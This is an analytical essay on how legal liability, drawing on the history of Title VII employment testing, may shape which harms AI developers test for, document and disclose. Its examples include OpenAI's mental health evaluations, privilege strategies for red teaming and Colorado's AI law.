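Companies pay to measure what could cost or save them money. Under Title VII, employers could be sued over a test with adverse impact, which gave them a reason to count who passed. If AI follows the same pattern, developers will test most thoroughly for the harms that people sue over, even if other harms are more common or more serious.

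OpenAI's behaviour fits this prediction. Two months after the Raines sued, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that the standard safety tests for new models would include emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide. The company also built a set of difficult long conversations, the kind in which GPT-4o had done worst.

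The announcement does not mention lawsuits, and some of this work had started earlier. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most*, published the day the Raines sued, that it was already working on both problems and that GPT-5 had improved on them. The suit against Character.AI was under way by then, so litigation may have influenced the earlier work too, but bad publicity or ordinary concern for users may also have influenced it.

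In a wider check, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) scored developers' own reports and found almost nothing about environmental, privacy or labour effects. Two of these gaps fit the prediction, because it is hard to sue a developer over its electricity use or over lost jobs. The privacy gap does not fit, because people do sue over privacy. Interviewees gave other reasons for the gaps, including a lack of meaningful evaluations and of staff to run them.

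If liability leads developers to measure a harm, they will probably also design around that measurement. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) uses a mathematical model of an AI company and a doctor. In the model, a doctor who relies on a tool that works less well for a disadvantaged group risks liability if a patient from that group gets the wrong treatment. The doctor can avoid this risk by not using the tool for those patients, so a rule meant to protect them can reduce their access to AI. If a rule instead requires equal accuracy, but accuracy is more expensive to improve for one group, the company often complies largely by making the tool worse for the other. These results are theoretical, but Nassau County's police exam reduced its racial gap in a similar way, by giving little weight to reasoning.

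### From advice to checklist

Judges who are not experts need something they can verify, and companies want to know how much testing is enough. A checklist suits both, which is how several courts in the 1970s came to treat psychologists' ideals as requirements.

AI law is still flexible. The EU's AI Act requires "state-of-the-art" evaluation, and California lets each large developer write its own safety framework. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) predicts the same drift that Edelman described in discrimination law. It cites privacy law, where regulators who lack specific requirements to apply have increasingly accepted symbolic structures, such as formal procedures, as evidence of compliance. The warning is reasonable, but no court has yet had to decide what counts as a state-of-the-art evaluation.

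Proposals for hiring tools are already reusing the old wording. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Civil Rights Standards for 21st Century Employment Selection Procedures* (2022) takes its definition of an employment decision largely from the Uniform Guidelines, and covers machine-scored paper tests as well as software. Borrowing a definition does little harm, but borrowing a list of required statistics would do more, especially for general AI models, because a list based on today's benchmarks could be out of date within a year.

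### More paperwork, but better evidence?

A company can buy an expert's report within weeks, but finding out whether a test predicts anything takes longer, and the answer may be unwelcome. After *Griggs*, work for industrial psychologists grew quickly, but the legal scholar Michael Selmi concluded that written exams had become harder to challenge in court without becoming better predictors of performance.

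*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for long-term evaluation of AI, warns that formal audits can decay into a ritual that produces "assurance documents without producing assurance", and that outside evaluators can become too close to the companies that pay them. Neither warning is evidence that either problem has occurred in AI.

OpenAI's mental health tests are contrary evidence, because the company compared its test results with real conversations. On its test for psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, the share of unacceptable responses fell 89%, from 73% with the August version of GPT-5 to 8% with the October version. The table compares such drops with OpenAI's estimates for actual use.

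| Topic | Drop in unacceptable responses on the test | Estimated drop in real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | About 80% |

The tests correctly predicted the direction of change all three times but overstated the improvement twice. Few developers have published even this much evidence that a safety test predicts behaviour in use. The evidence is limited because OpenAI used the same definitions of a bad response in the tests and in actual use, and better responses do not prove that users were better off. More than 170 clinicians helped with the project, but when they judged the same responses they agreed only 71–77% of the time. According to an addendum to the GPT-5 safety report, OpenAI uses language models to grade its standard safety tests, so those grades also need to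 be checked against the clinicians' judgments.

### Leaving fewer numbers behind

An employer could avoid a damaging pass rate by replacing its exam with an interview, but an AI developer can't stop testing, because building a good model requires measuring what it does. The prediction for AI is therefore narrower: developers will keep testing but write down and publish less about harm.

Lawyers already advise companies to keep some AI test results confidential. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* (Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke) notes that thorough red teaming leaves a "considerable paper trail", which gives companies a reason not to create one. It recommends two separate teams, one testing for business purposes and the other working for outside lawyers, whose results may then be privileged. It considers it safest to disclose nothing from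 the second team's tests, or as little as possible. Opposing lawyers can still question employees about what the system does.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports something similar in insurance against cyberattacks, where insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and bury an investigation's findings because those findings could prove negligence. Other companies then can't learn from the attack.

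Social media companies offer a closer precedent. According to court filings described in ThePrint's *US filings allege Meta shut down internal research after it found ‘evidence’* (2025), Meta stopped a study in 2020 after finding that Facebook harmed users' mental health. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Meta has also denied that its lawyers could approve or reject research projects. In response, Jason Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the Senate that company lawyers reviewed research on sensitive subjects, such as harm to children, at every stage. Both disputes are about motives, which outsiders can't easily verify.

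Meta's internal records later helped persuade juries that the company had not done enough to protect young users. The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* suggests that some AI companies may now be less willing to fund research that could expose harm. But involving lawyers does not always keep research secret. MLex (2026) reported that a federal judge rejected some of Meta's redactions in August 2026 because the lawyers had been giving business advice, not legal advice.

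AI developers still leave plenty of evidence. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect lawyers to have "a historic paper trail to tap". OpenAI published its mental health results, including its August model's poor scores, while the Raines were suing it. But those scores also made the new model look better. A bad result published for a model that a company was about to sell would be stronger evidence that companies will disclose bad results.

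### When the data turn against the rule

Employers and agencies ran many validation studies because of the law. Researchers pooled these with others and argued that most workplaces did not need to run their own. The results of mandatory AI evaluations could likewise be used to argue against requiring them. If 30 new models in a row pass a required test for catastrophic risk, developers will argue that the test is a waste of money.

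Thirty passes would be weaker evidence than they sound. Suppose each new model had a 9% chance of being dangerous enough to fail, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 would pass is

0.91³⁰ ≈ 6%,

so a run of passes could not rule out a serious risk. If the test itself were poor, the passes would mean even less.

There is no clear example of this yet for general AI. The nearest case comes from hiring, and it is an argument for a stricter rule instead, because data from pymetrics showed that a pooled audit can miss adverse impact in particular jobs. This pattern also depends on companies sharing their results, since nobody can pool results that lawyers keep confidential.

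### Repeal before the science changes

Lawmakers revise rules much less often than researchers revise methods. Opponents also have little reason to fix a rule's statistics if they can get rid of the whole rule on constitutional or political grounds. The Uniform Guidelines kept three outdated categories of validity for decades, but the Justice Department objected to the Guidelines in 2026 mainly on equal protection grounds.

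Colorado's 2024 AI law faced the same objection much sooner. The AI company xAI challenged it in court in April 2026. The Justice Department asked to join the case, arguing that the state violated the Constitution by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact. In May the legislature replaced the law before it took effect, by votes of 34 to 1 and 57 to 6.

The new version of Colorado's AI law drops the duty to take care to avoid discrimination and the required risk programmes and impact assessments, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Companies will instead have to keep records, tell people when software influences an important decision, and offer human review after a bad outcome, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, whereas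 Title VII lets rejected applicants sue. Until 2030, a company will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act.

The change had other causes besides the lawsuit. The governor had reservations when he signed the original law, and legislators had already tried to amend it in 2025. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the repeal to wider fears of overregulation, which also showed in federal efforts to override state laws and in an agreement among EU bodies to delay their own AI Act. Colorado therefore supports only half of the prediction, because politics ended the law before it had time to fall behind the science.

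### What would prove these predictions wrong

A prediction that fits any outcome is useless, so each of the six needs an observation that would count against it.

| Prediction | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Developers measure what triggers liability | Over several years, testing expands just as fast for harms that nobody sues over |
| Flexible guidance becomes a checklist | Courts and regulators regularly accept sound evaluations that miss a listed item, and reject complete ones that do not predict behaviour in use |
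| Documentation grows faster than validity | The share of evaluations that developers check against results in use rises as quickly as the number of evaluations |
| Companies leave fewer numbers behind | After losing a major case, developers publish as many bad results about models on sale as they did before |
| Compliance data undermine the rule | After ten years of mandatory reports, nobody has used them successfully to weaken or replace the requirement |
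| Rules outlast their science and fall for other reasons | Regulators update testing rules every few years, or repeal one because research showed that it did not work |

### Where AI differs

Title VII was unusually good at producing validation studies, partly because it put the burden of proof on the employer. A person harmed by a chatbot usually carries most of that burden, so an American developer has less need for strong evidence of validity. Patterns that depend on companies having to justify themselves, including the growth of checklists and expert reports, should therefore be weaker in the United States than in Europe, where courts will be able to presume that a product is defective if a company withholds evidence.

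Hiring also produces outcomes that are easy to count. With 120 applicants, the insurance company had enough data to show a 30-point gap in hiring rates. Many AI harms are far rarer. To be 95% confident that a chatbot fails in fewer than one conversation in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 realistic test conversations without a single failure, because

(1 − 1/100,000)³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Counting harm after release is difficult too. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only about 4% of the messages it flags will contain such signs.

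Disputes over what caused a clear harm may protect AI developers less than one would expect, particularly if their own records look bad. In a social media trial in March 2026, the two sides did not agree on a definition of the addiction at issue, and the companies disputed that their products had caused one young woman's problems. The jurors still found, by ten votes to two, that Meta and YouTube had known their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute said the juries had seen a significant gap between the companies' claims and their internal evidence.

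Who pays the lawyers affects which cases reach court. Under Title VII, a judge can order a losing employer to pay the worker's lawyers, so a lawyer can afford to take a case over modest lost wages. In American injury cases, each side normally pays its own lawyers, so plaintiffs' lawyers look for cases involving death or serious injury. If a chatbot's bad tax advice costs a million people $20 each, the harm is $20 million, but hardly anyone will sue alone. Class actions and suits by state attorneys general can address some of these harms. Otherwise, liability will encourage testing for severe harms much more than for small, widespread ones.

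The largest difference may be that AI models change much faster than employment tests did. The Wonderlic was much the same test in 1971, when the Supreme Court ruled, as it had been in 1965, so employers could apply the ruling directly. By the time a court decides whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o properly, few people will care about that model. A ruling could still matter if it concerned the testing process, such as whether a developer must test a product in long conversations before selling it for that use.

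### The case against the comparison

Much of the scholarship connecting employment testing with AI is about discrimination, where the connection is closest. For example, *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) contrasts psychologists' principles, under which fairness does not require equal outcomes, with employment law, under which outcomes matter more. This difference is important for evaluating a hiring tool but has little to do with testing whether a chatbot helps someone make a weapon.

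*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* also warns that treating models like people could help developers avoid liability by shifting blame onto the model. Character.AI, for example, argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech. This is a good objection to comparing a chatbot to a job applicant, but it is weaker here because this analogy compares the chatbot to the employer's test.

A sceptic could make the more damaging argument that this history adds little to our understanding of most AI injury suits. Disparate impact law applied only to tests that excluded more of one group, and the arguments over race, quotas and the Constitution all followed from that. Most AI injury suits don't compare groups, so on this view the only lesson that carries over is that companies respond to incentives, which was already obvious.

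That argument rebuts the prediction that courts will strike down rules on constitutional grounds, at least for AI laws that do not mention group differences. It is less convincing about the problems with evidence. Employers hired psychologists who designed weak studies, courts struggled to judge those studies, and publishers avoided collecting awkward data. These problems can arise without a racial gap, in any legal dispute where one side controls the evidence and the science is unsettled.

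### How much can one history show?

Employment testing is one case from one country, and we can't observe how it would have developed without Title VII. Comparing it with fields where regulators or insurers set the tests offers a rough check on whether lawsuits caused the patterns.

Car makers design for the test even when no lawsuit is involved. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research group, began a crash test in which only the outer quarter of a car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened their cars. In 2016 the Institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with its top driver's-side rating, and only one would have earned the top rating on that side too. Evidently any test with money at stake can have this effect, so if AI developers also design for the test, that would not show that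 liability caused it.

Drug regulation suggests that validity does not have to lag behind paperwork. Since 1962, American law has required manufacturers to show in well-controlled studies that a new drug works before they sell it, whether or not anyone has complained. Regulators can still accept the wrong criterion. They approved encainide and flecainide because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested whether the drugs kept heart attack patients alive, reported in 1991 that 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. Those results still apply because the drugs have not changed, but a trial of an AI model goes out of date much sooner.

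Researchers could better isolate the effect of lawsuits by following the same developers over several years and comparing their testing for harms that reached court with their testing for equally serious harms that did not. They could use published safety reports, provided developers keep reporting the same results after people start suing over them.
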